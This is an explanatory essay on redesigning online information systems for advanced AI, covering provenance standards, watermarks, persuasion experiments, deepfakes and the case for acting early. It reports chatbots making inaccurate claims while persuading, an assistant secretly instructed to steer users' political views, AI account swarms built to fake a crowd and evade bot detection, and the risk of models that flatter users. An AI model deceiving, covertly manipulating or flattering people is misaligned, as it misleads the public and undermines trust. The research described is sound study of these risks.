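# Redesigning digital information ecosystems in preparation for advanced AI

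## What is an information ecosystem, and what would redesigning it involve?

An information ecosystem is the people, organisations, platforms and software through which a society produces information, spreads it and judges whether to believe it. It includes newspapers, search engines, university laboratories, family group chats and readers' habits. Since about 2018, researchers, companies and governments have proposed changes to how these parts work online, because AI systems can produce text, pictures, voices and video that people struggle to tell from the real thing. Many of the proposals are meant to prepare for advanced AI, meaning systems markedly more capable than those in public use now, including ones that act on their own at scale.

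The word "ecosystem" comes from biology, and scholars use it loosely. *Information Ecosystems and Democracy* (Mansell, Durach et al., 2025) defines an information ecosystem as a system of people, practices, values and technologies in a particular environment. It divides the technology into an infrastructure layer of cables, data centres, standards and protocols, and a service layer of search engines, messaging apps and social networks. This division matters for redesign because a standard for storing a file's history in the file itself can affect every service built on it, while a change to one company's feed affects only that company's users.

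Mansell and colleagues also treat calling an ecosystem "healthy" as a value judgment, and expect disputes over how it works to continue indefinitely. Any redesign therefore raises the question of who decides what counts as better. That question is fairly uncontroversial for a signature on a photograph, but much more contentious for a feed that promotes some political posts over others.

### Three stages, and the idea of epistemic security

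It helps to divide the ecosystem into production, distribution and assessment. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses this division when it defines epistemic security ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. A longer abstract of the same work adds "acquired", for the point at which people take the information in. This step can be treated as the last part of distribution without much loss.

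The definition concerns processes, so a society can be epistemically secure and still contain plenty of falsehood if its newsrooms, laboratories, feeds and readers mostly separate true claims from false ones.

The stages tend to fail together. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) gives the example of the riots that followed an attack in Southport, England, in July 2024. Production failed first, because official information came late. Fabricated stories about the attacker's identity then spread rapidly on social media, and enough people believed them to feed incitement against Muslims and migrants. Nothing in Seger's account depends on AI. AI is probably best seen as an extra load on a system that was already weak. Mansell and colleagues also decline to name technology as the principal cause of democratic fragility.

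### Authentication, verification and transparency

People often say "fact-checking" when they mean one of three different jobs. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, distinguishes them using an example. A photograph shows a piece of a missile outside a school, with the claim that it came from an Iranian missile that fell there on a particular day.

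Authentication means establishing that an item is what its source claims it is: here, that a camera really took this picture and nobody generated or doctored it. Verification means establishing that what the item says or shows is true: here, that the fragment really is Iranian and really fell on the school that day. Reporters at the New York Times took the second question to outside experts, because nothing in the image file could settle it. The photograph can be perfectly genuine and the claim about it false. (The reverse happens too. Someone can illustrate a real strike with an invented picture.)

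Transparency, the third job, means showing the audience how a producer of information reached its conclusions and what interests drive it. Some newsrooms now run sidebars on how they reported a story, or link to the source documents.

Authentication is easily confused with verification because it is so well suited to engineering. Provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what happened to it afterwards, can do much to authenticate a photograph, but it does little to help with verification. Schellmann and colleagues also observe that current tools are better at judging whether an image is authentic than whether the person presenting it is who they claim to be.

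### Faking, checking and denying

Careful reporting has always cost more than making things up. Schellmann and colleagues argue that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) widens this gap in three ways.

Fake content is cheap to produce and getting cheaper. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026), a background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, cites CounterCloud, an experiment in which an automated system collected articles, wrote rebuttals, attributed them to invented journalists and simulated readers' comments. The system cost about 400 dollars a month to run.

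Checking information is slow and may get slower. A reporter who doubted a document could once look up the organisation's website or call its office. Now the website may be fake and the voice on the phone may be cloned, so the reporter has to verify them before using them to check the document.

Denying the truth costs almost nothing. Anyone can call a genuine recording machine-made, and the accusation can do its work without being true.

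Şimşek argues that the market makes this worse. Platforms pay for reach and engagement, which a cheap fake can earn as easily as an expensive investigation, and this weakens the incentive to invest in reliable information.

Still, the size of the gap depends on circumstances. AI makes some checking easier too, and many newsrooms used machine-learning tools to search the enormous Epstein files for stories. Checking also depends on what evidence is available, as a case from 2018 shows. Somebody altered a picture of a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that the student appeared to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed the fakes, but *Deep Fakes*, by the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), explains that the damage stayed limited because the real image was already in wide circulation and available at its source, journalists were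 paying close attention, and the fakes were poor. Better AI will make fakes more convincing, and most fakes never get close attention from journalists. Much of the work of redesign is therefore making originals easy to find, including in cases that involve nobody famous or newsworthy.

Chesney and Citron also named the denial problem the "liar's dividend", meaning the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake once everyone knows that fakes are common. It is a side effect of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video, usually of real people doing or saying things they never did. A politician caught on a real tape only has to tell an audience that has heard of deepfakes that the tape is one. As Chesney and Citron point out, the dividend therefore grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds.

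Şimşek reports that during the Iran war of March 2026, people labelled authentic footage as AI-generated and backed the label with forensic-looking analysis. In a nastier variant, someone makes a slight AI edit to a real recording, waits for detection software to find the traces, and then offers them as proof that the whole recording is fake. This deception succeeds even though the software has worked correctly.

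### Five families of proposal

Proposals for redesign fall into five families, each aimed mainly at one or two of the stages.

- Signed records of origin attach to a file a cryptographically signed history of where it came from and how people edited it; the record begins at production and helps at assessment, if it survives distribution.
- Marks on AI output identify content as machine-made from the moment an AI system generates it, so they too begin at production and serve whoever assesses the content later.
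- Proof of personhood lets users show that a real human is behind an account, which acts on distribution by making it harder for one operator to pose as a crowd.
- Changes to ranking and context alter which posts a feed promotes (distribution) and what explanatory notes appear beside them (assessment).
- AI systems that check claims compare a statement with sources on behalf of a reader or reporter, and so act on assessment.

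The main open standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The signed record is called a manifest, and users see it as Content Credentials. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself that software can detect. Under European law, the provider, which makes an AI system, has to add a machine-readable mark to its output, and the deployer, which uses the system professionally, has to give deepfakes a label that people can see or hear. A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which person. Bridging-based ranking promotes content valued by people who usually disagree with each other.

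The first two families, signed records and marks on AI output, rely on different people's cooperation. A signed record helps someone who wants the audience to believe them, such as a photographer in a war zone. A mark on AI output helps only when the company behind the AI system has built it in, whether by choice or because it had to. A forger who uses a system without this feature will produce unmarked output and will not volunteer a signature.

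Some problems are beyond the reach of both. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp about the British bank Metro Bank led customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. According to Seger, the rumours seemed credible because the bank's share price really had fallen. They didn't need a fake image, so there was no forgery for a signed record to expose. Such a case calls for something closer to the last two families, or for a credible denial that reaches people quickly.

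### How this differs from removing posts and teaching caution

The familiar responses to false information are taking down bad posts and teaching people to be more careful. Redesigning the infrastructure is a different approach, though in practice it would be used alongside them.

Removal deals with one item at a time, usually after people have seen it, and someone has to judge each one. That puts moderators on the slow, laborious side of the asymmetry. It also gives someone the power to rule on what is true. Chesney and Citron oppose a flat ban on deepfakes partly because officials could use it against parody or unpopular opinions, and they doubt it would survive in an American court. Platforms can remove more than governments can, but Schellmann and colleagues describe platforms' interventions as mostly defensive, a reaction to advertisers or to the threat of regulation. A signature scheme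 or a ranking rule, by contrast, applies to every item in the same way, without a separate ruling on each. Schellmann and colleagues compare shared infrastructure for verification to the wire services, which once let many newspapers pool their reporting. They think such infrastructure remains underdeveloped, while most current effort goes into individual journalists' own checks or into moderation by platforms.

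Media literacy aims to improve how people assess information. Nobody can check every claim, so people rely on quick signals such as search ranking, the number of likes, or whether a website looks professional. AI makes those signals easy to fake, so teaching people to read them more carefully helps little, and teaching general suspicion enlarges the liar's dividend. Redesign tries to supply signals that are hard to fake. People would still need to be taught what the new signals mean, for example that a signed photograph can accompany a false claim. Seger lists media literacy and content provenance separately among seven priorities for government, which also include local news and cybersecurity.

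Redesign can also do harm. In *Deepfakes*, Chesney and Citron (2018) imagined a service that would log a customer's movements, communications and surroundings so completely that it could disprove any fake about them. The service might well work, but it would also give one company a record of everything its customers did. Government investigators could obtain that record, and Chesney and Citron thought the harm to privacy would be profound. Seger and colleagues (2020) warned more generally against treating epistemic threats as a list of separate problems with a narrow fix for each, because a fix for one can make another worse.

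### From the first warnings to rules in force

- February 2018: Chesney and Citron published that essay on the website Lawfare. In July Chesney and Citron posted a draft of the longer paper on deepfakes, which the California Law Review published in December 2019.
- October 2020: Seger and colleagues published their definition of epistemic security.
- 2022: companies released generative AI to the public, which, as Mansell and colleagues note, made the tools of manipulation cheaper and easier to get.
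- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act entered into force, with its duties due to apply in steps, according to the law firm Houthoff, in *AI Act* (2026).
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AI Transparency Act, out of concern over deceptive deepfakes, as the National Law Review recounts.
- 2 August 2026: the EU's transparency rules began to apply. Chatbots must now disclose that they are AI, deepfakes must carry labels, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* became operative on the same day, after lawmakers had put it back from January.
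- 2 December 2026: the marking duty reached AI systems that were already on the EU market before August, under the timetable that the European Commission (2026) had set out.

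## How much has AI harmed public information so far?

Researchers have measured AI's effect on political opinion most closely, and the harm there looks small so far. Chatbots are very good at changing the minds of people who argue with them, but people seldom do so outside experiments. There is less evidence on fakes, false denials and networks of AI accounts, and some of it may be out of date because AI has improved since it was collected.

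### The case that the fears were overblown

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier gave the best-known sceptical response to the fear that AI would increase the amount of misinformation. They argued that there was already far more of it than anyone could read, and that demand limits its spread. A small minority, often strongly partisan or deeply distrustful of institutions, consumes most misinformation, and making it cheaper to produce gives everyone else no reason to start.

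The fear that AI would make misinformation more convincing also seems overstated, because crude material already works on people who want to believe it, and anyone who wanted a polished fake could already use photo-editing software. The evidence that tailoring messages to each reader makes them much more persuasive was weak, and a tailored message still has to reach its target.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, checked this kind of argument against the elections of 2024 in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). The 78 cases came from a database that the magazine WIRED had compiled. In half of them Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, they judged that somebody could have made a similar fake without AI at modest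 cost. They concluded that political misinformation has political causes, and that controls on AI would do little about them. (A list of reported cases leaves out whatever circulated unreported in private chats, and it can't measure votes.)

Both arguments were mostly about things people read or look at. Since then, much of the research has moved to AI that argues back.

### Persuasion in experiments

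In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, one of the models, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model, so earlier findings about static text probably understate how persuasive chatbots can be.

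In the same experiments, bigger models persuaded more, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in initial training. Later training could matter more, as two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a model to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Personalisation added less than half a point, much as the sceptics had expected.

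The instruction most effective at persuading people was to supply facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, and it also beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Across the conditions, chatbots that made more checkable claims were more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that 81% were broadly accurate, but the share fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

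*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this and related research, judged AI a very good but probably not superhuman persuader, and noted that chatbots had the least effect in the polarised United States when the subject was a well-known national candidate. Within months, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) contradicted the judgment about superhuman persuasion. It compared AI with skilled persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm were less persuasive than the debaters.

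Speed explains much of the gap. The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words in a minute and a half each, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to human length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Worryingly for public information, listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The share of such claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with the listener's sense of having heard lies.

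But most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The shift from AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign relying on this effect would do best to reach people shortly before they vote.

Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14,779 British adults who talked with AI about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed, with their own names and email addresses, by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the instruction to supply facts produced the fewest. The extra signatures came mainly from people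 who already sympathised with the cause. So AI could mobilise many people without changing opinion polls much.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these participants were paid to take part, and the chatbot tried to persuade them from the start. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, file upload and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups had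 an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

In a study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. When the researchers treated one of their questions as an imaginary ballot, the open conversation shifted 21% of votes. The hidden persuasion shifted about 1%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

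In the hidden campaign, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. The messages that did appear were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. People predicted to give the assistant more openings to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views shifted no more than other people's. Some users also noticed. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

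This is the strongest recent evidence for the sceptics, and it fits their point that attention is scarce. Basic income should have been an easy subject, because most Americans have no firm view on it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. But Velez and colleagues gave the assistant deliberately restrained instructions and did not specially train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. A determined company could probably do somewhat better, at a greater risk of detection.

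The result also covers only assistants that wait for the user to raise a topic. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. In those conversations, the persuader chooses the subject. Voters can still ignore the messages, and how many reply matters more than a small further gain in persuasiveness.

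### Telling fakes from real media

People are bad at spotting synthetic media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people judged correctly 55.5% of the time, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), a Microsoft study, reports on an online quiz in which about 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. Both studies used fakes from older AI systems, so people would probably do worse against current ones.

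Becoming more suspicious doesn't seem to make people more accurate, according to research cited in *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026). In the paper's own survey, 21 specialists rated the threat from deepfake video at 6.4 and from AI-written text at 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample is small and many of the respondents already work on disinformation, so the scores are better evidence of what experts fear than of how much damage AI has done.

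In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Lupa and the university FAAP counted at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026, before the official election campaign began. Detection tools frequently failed to identify them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). Forty viral items is a problem for fact-checkers, but the count doesn't measure how many voters believed them.

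The clearest damage so far is in fraud, where failing to spot a fake has direct consequences. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts a case that Hong Kong police described in early 2024. An employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, but criminals had fabricated it from public recordings. The employee authorised large transfers to several accounts. Fooling one person for an hour is easier than swinging an election, which requires fooling a great many people, most of whom have other sources and a settled view. The sceptics' argument about demand is also much weaker for fraud, because the victim wasn't looking for a story to believe.

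### Does it pay to call a true report fake?

The liar's dividend has some experimental support, with a large exception. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician and then saw one of several invented responses. In some, the politician suggested that nobody could know what was true any more, and in others the politician accused opponents of making the story up, which invites supporters to rally behind the politician.

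Both kinds of denial won back support when participants had read about the scandal, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They largely failed when participants had seen the politician on video. The denials did not lower participants' general trust in the media.

The tactic's failure against video may not last. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno collected their answers before convincing AI video was widely available, when "that video is fake" was a much harder claim to make. Şimşek's examples from the Iran war show that people already use the tactic against video, but not how often it succeeds. Ferrara argues that societies may rationally come to discount digital evidence altogether, because checking it costs more than it is worth. That is a prediction from the economics of faking and checking, illustrated with individual cases. The experiments so far support a narrower claim, that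 a politician in trouble can sometimes gain by lying about the evidence.

### Coordinated AI accounts

Making an opinion look popular may be a more worrying use of AI than persuading people one conversation at a time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while each says something different. The agents adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Older bot networks repeated the same text on a schedule, so software could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike, but a swarm could evade this check.

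The cases that Schroeder and colleagues treat as observed are more modest, and none meets their definition of a swarm. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets now feed into political debate. A pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, probably so that the text will be collected for training AI models.

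The rest of their account is a projection, which they label as conditional. One operator might run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in wording, and plant the same view in unconnected communities so that it seems to have support everywhere. People take cues from what others appear to think, and pooled judgments are reliable only if they are independent. CounterCloud, the automated propaganda system described earlier, suggests that producing the content is already affordable.

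Whether it would work is less clear. Schroeder and colleagues point to the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which people ran the fake accounts. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human labour, which AI removes. A sceptic would say that the content reached so few people because few wanted it, and that AI doesn't change that. The field experiment on basic income can't settle the disagreement, because a swarm can join existing political arguments instead of waiting for someone to mention politics. A swarm also works by faking a crowd, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

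### The 2026 midterms

AI had become an ordinary campaign expense by the American elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, mainly because spending that year was under $50,000. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

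By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, backed by $137 million in spending. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the videos did not disclose their use of AI. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the group's researchers, blame the missing disclosures on a patchwork of state laws.

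The true share of AI ads that lack a disclosure is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) says the resulting totals are surely too low. These methods easily find ads with disclaimers but can miss those with neither a disclaimer nor an obvious deepfake.

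"Made with AI" also describes very different uses. Some ads used AI to generate a shot of a handshake that would once have come from a stock library. Others made an opponent appear to say things they had never said. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. An earlier ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee is harder to classify. As PolitiFact explained, it used fabricated footage of Talarico reading aloud posts that he really had written.

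After the midterms, the sceptics' list of 78 deepfakes from around the world in 2024 is no longer much guide to how often campaigns use AI. But the midterms fit the sceptics' other point fairly well, because the money came from parties and their allies, who had political reasons to mislead before they had AI. Simon still holds that AI won't significantly sway elections soon, and argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the danger is a steady loss of trust in institutions. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, similarly worries that voters will give up on knowing what to believe.

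Political advertising generally has small effects on votes. Velez and colleagues compare the tiny shift from their hidden chatbot to the effect of ordinary campaign ads on how people rate a candidate. Unless AI ads work much better than the ones they replaced, the $187 million spent on them probably changed few minds, though a few votes can decide a close race.

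## Why redesign before more powerful AI arrives instead of waiting?

Outside fraud, the measured harm to public information is still modest, so the case for an early redesign depends mainly on what happens next. Four arguments support it: new infrastructure takes years to spread, early choices are hard to undo, societies will need reliable information for every other decision about AI, and records made before forgery becomes easy will be worth more than records made afterwards. Someone can accept one argument without the others, and they don't all support the same measures.

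### Lead time

A digital signature on a photograph helps the public only if cameras add it, apps keep it, feeds or browsers show it, and people know what it means. These changes will take years, and advanced AI may arrive sooner. If both are true, the work has to start before the need is obvious.

HTTPS, the encrypted version of an ordinary web connection, is a good comparison because it also relies on signatures. A certification authority, a company that browsers trust, signs a certificate linking a cryptographic key to a website, and the browser checks it. HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but in 2015 only 30% to 45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used it, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The share rose to between 95% and 99% by about 2020 and then levelled off. Chrome added an optional warning before unencrypted connections in 2022 but turned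 it on for all users only in October 2026, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*.

The warning about unencrypted sites had to wait until most sites used encryption, because users would otherwise have seen it too often to tolerate. Thompson and colleagues say that stronger measures became possible only once adoption was nearly universal. Signed photographs probably face the same problem. A missing signature means little while most honest pictures have none, so much of the benefit comes late, and a slow start delays it further.

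The last few percent of unencrypted visits persisted because many of the organisations responsible had not given switching any attention, although they could have done it without great difficulty.

That detail also weakens the argument, because it suggests that much of the delay was due to neglect. A company with enough control can move much faster. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, gave websites until 15 March 2027 to replace any certificate that traces back to an authority using P-256, a common type of signing key. After that, visitors to sites that haven't done so will see a full-page warning. So a change to the security of the whole web can take a little over three months if one browser can force it and the replacement already exists.

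No single company holds that position for photographs and video. Camera makers, editing software, newsrooms, messaging apps and social networks all handle the same file, and any of them can drop the signature. The lead-time argument therefore seems sound for changes that need cooperation along the whole chain, but it is weak for changes that one or two large platforms could make alone.

### Lock-in and the Collingridge dilemma

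The Collingridge dilemma, described by David Collingridge in 1980, is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, so many habits and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Advocates of early redesign argue that waiting could make change harder, because people are now working out which AI tools to trust and companies are working out how those tools will make money. If these habits and business models last, a small change today may do more than a large one in ten years.

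The internet's history offers some support for acting early. As MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, early decisions still shape the internet, including the protocols that computers use to exchange data and Section 230, the American law that largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The research organisation Forethought describes several ways early AI systems could have similarly lasting effects. People may stay with a mediocre early tool because they have come to trust it. Early systems also set users' expectations, which determine what kind of system will sell. And AI output ends up in later models' training data, so those models repeat its errors.

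Reputation is another source of lock-in, because an institution that wants people to believe it in a crisis needs a track record, which takes years to build. Acting early may also make agreement easier. Nobody yet knows which side of most political disputes a very capable AI checker would favour, so rival parties might agree now on how to test one. Once the checker starts giving answers, any party that dislikes them has a reason to reject the test. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that countries have more reason to promise to share the benefits of advanced AI while none of them knows who will develop it first.

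Forethought argues that feedback loops could leave societies with much better or much worse collective reasoning than they have ever had. Good information helps people recognise good sources and improve the ones they use, while bad information makes this harder. These loops used to be slower because it took human effort to keep pushing in one direction and people had time to adapt. AI could do that work with little human effort and change things faster than people can adapt. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution, in which good reasoning built on itself, and cults that cut members off from sceptical relatives. These examples show that such loops exist, but not how strong they will be with AI. Forethought also accepts that people can be persuaded only so far and that events sometimes show them they are wrong.

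The main reply uses the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that nobody yet knows what the system will have to withstand. Mistakes are therefore likely, and they will be hard to undo if early choices stick. For example, a law might require a particular watermark that forgers learn to remove within a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think many of the challenges of a very fast technological transition would be impossible to foresee, even for someone trying hard.

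Early standards can also entrench large firms, which can afford the engineers, audits and committee seats. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) names rules that unintentionally favour large firms as one of the forces concentrating the AI market. Lovén proposes building provenance and verification infrastructure as a commons, a resource its users govern together, rather than as company products.

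Lovén also argues that a partial reform can be worse than none, because people who stand to gain will exploit whatever is missing. In Lovén's example, publishing an AI model so that outsiders can inspect it achieves little if only a few companies own the computers needed to run it. The argument is theoretical, but a similar problem could arise with photos and videos. If large news agencies can sign theirs and bystanders can't, a bystander's genuine video of police violence may look suspicious merely because it is unsigned.

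Surveillance may be the worst mistake to lock in. Forethought warns that governments or private actors could use AI to monitor what people say in great detail and punish them for it. A system that tied every upload to a verified person would leave a later government with much of the infrastructure it needs to do this.

Collingridge recommended decisions that remain easy to correct. For information systems, that probably means open standards with several competing suppliers, laws that set a goal without requiring a particular technique, and fixed dates for review. This approach gives up some of the permanence that makes early action attractive, but that seems worthwhile when so little is known.

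### Every other decision depends on information

The most ambitious argument concerns what the information is for. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Advanced AI will force societies to make many large decisions quickly, and some will be hard to reverse.
2. People can't make those decisions well without reliable shared information.
3. AI may damage that information before it is good enough, and trusted enough, to repair it.
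4. So the repair should begin before the decisions arrive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI takes over much of the work of research and technology advances by a century in less than ten years. They use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate how little time this could leave for decisions. At ten times the speed, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

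Forethought's examples of the decisions ahead include what to do about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, whether AI systems should have rights, and who gets the resources of outer space. There are also more ordinary examples, such as whether a new model is safe to release or whether a rival country is keeping to an agreement.

The third step of the argument is the most open to attack, because if AI will soon be brilliant at sorting truth from falsehood, we could wait and let it do the repairs. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in many cases. For example, they see little point in expanding the manual search for new drugs if AI is about to do the job far faster. But waiting fails when the harm occurs before AI can help, or when an opportunity closes in the meantime. They think damage to collective reasoning could come early, because AI might be able to disrupt it before anyone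 can use AI to govern the disruption competently.

There is some reason to expect that order, because developers can improve AI fastest where they can quickly check whether it succeeded. An advertiser learns within hours which message worked, while a government may wait years to learn whether policy advice was any good. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But checking a quotation or a statistic has a fairly clear right answer, so AI help with that part of the job may well come in time.

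MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall, partly because users will tend to choose honest and reliable models. A more pessimistic view is that societies could lose any common way of deciding what is true. Fact-checks persuade people who already agree on what counts as evidence, and an AI forecaster earns trust through a long record, which a very fast transition leaves no time to build. Many people also like to hear that they are right, so competition may favor models that flatter them. The full version of this view assumes that AI will overturn basic beliefs faster than people can absorb, and there is no evidence of that yet. But the points about trust and flattery don't depend on that assumption, and they are good reasons to doubt that competition alone will fix the problem.

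Officials may be unable to use AI advice even when it is excellent. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention procurement rules, worries about confidential data, and unfamiliarity with AI as possible obstacles. A more capable model won't remove these by itself, so governments have reason to start addressing them now.

A more practical objection is that the argument doesn't show which redesign to choose. Many decisions about AI depend on technical claims, such as whether a safety test was sound, and a digitally signed photograph doesn't help anyone judge those. If the main worry is dependence on shared information, the case is stronger for independent testers, competent journalism and tools for checking arguments than for marking AI-generated images.

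### Resilience without an intelligence explosion

Much of the case for early redesign holds even without dramatic forecasts about AI. Kapoor and colleagues regard AI as transformative, but expect the speed of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves. They call resilience, society's capacity to cope with harm when prevention fails, the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Their idea of resilience covers far more than information, and they criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged. If organisations change more slowly than the technology, that is a reason to start reforming them early.

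Seger bases the argument on weaknesses that already exist. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts to map how four imagined crises might unfold in Britain. In one, hostile states spend months eroding confidence in the banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. Small, real thefts from accounts then become public, and people take them as proof of a cover-up. Fake videos of trusted financial figures spread, customers rush to move their money, and the banks' systems fail under the load.

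Each element of the sequence has some precedent, although a workshop can't show how likely the whole sequence is. The experts found no single measure that would prevent all four crises, but Seger's seven priorities for government came up in every crisis. This recurrence is a better reason to invest in those areas than any one scenario, because the investment would help in crises nobody imagined, including ones unrelated to AI.

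### Records from before forgery was easy

Timestamping is the clearest example of an opportunity that waiting would lose. A timestamp made in 2026 will still be useful in 2040, but nobody can honestly create it after 2026.

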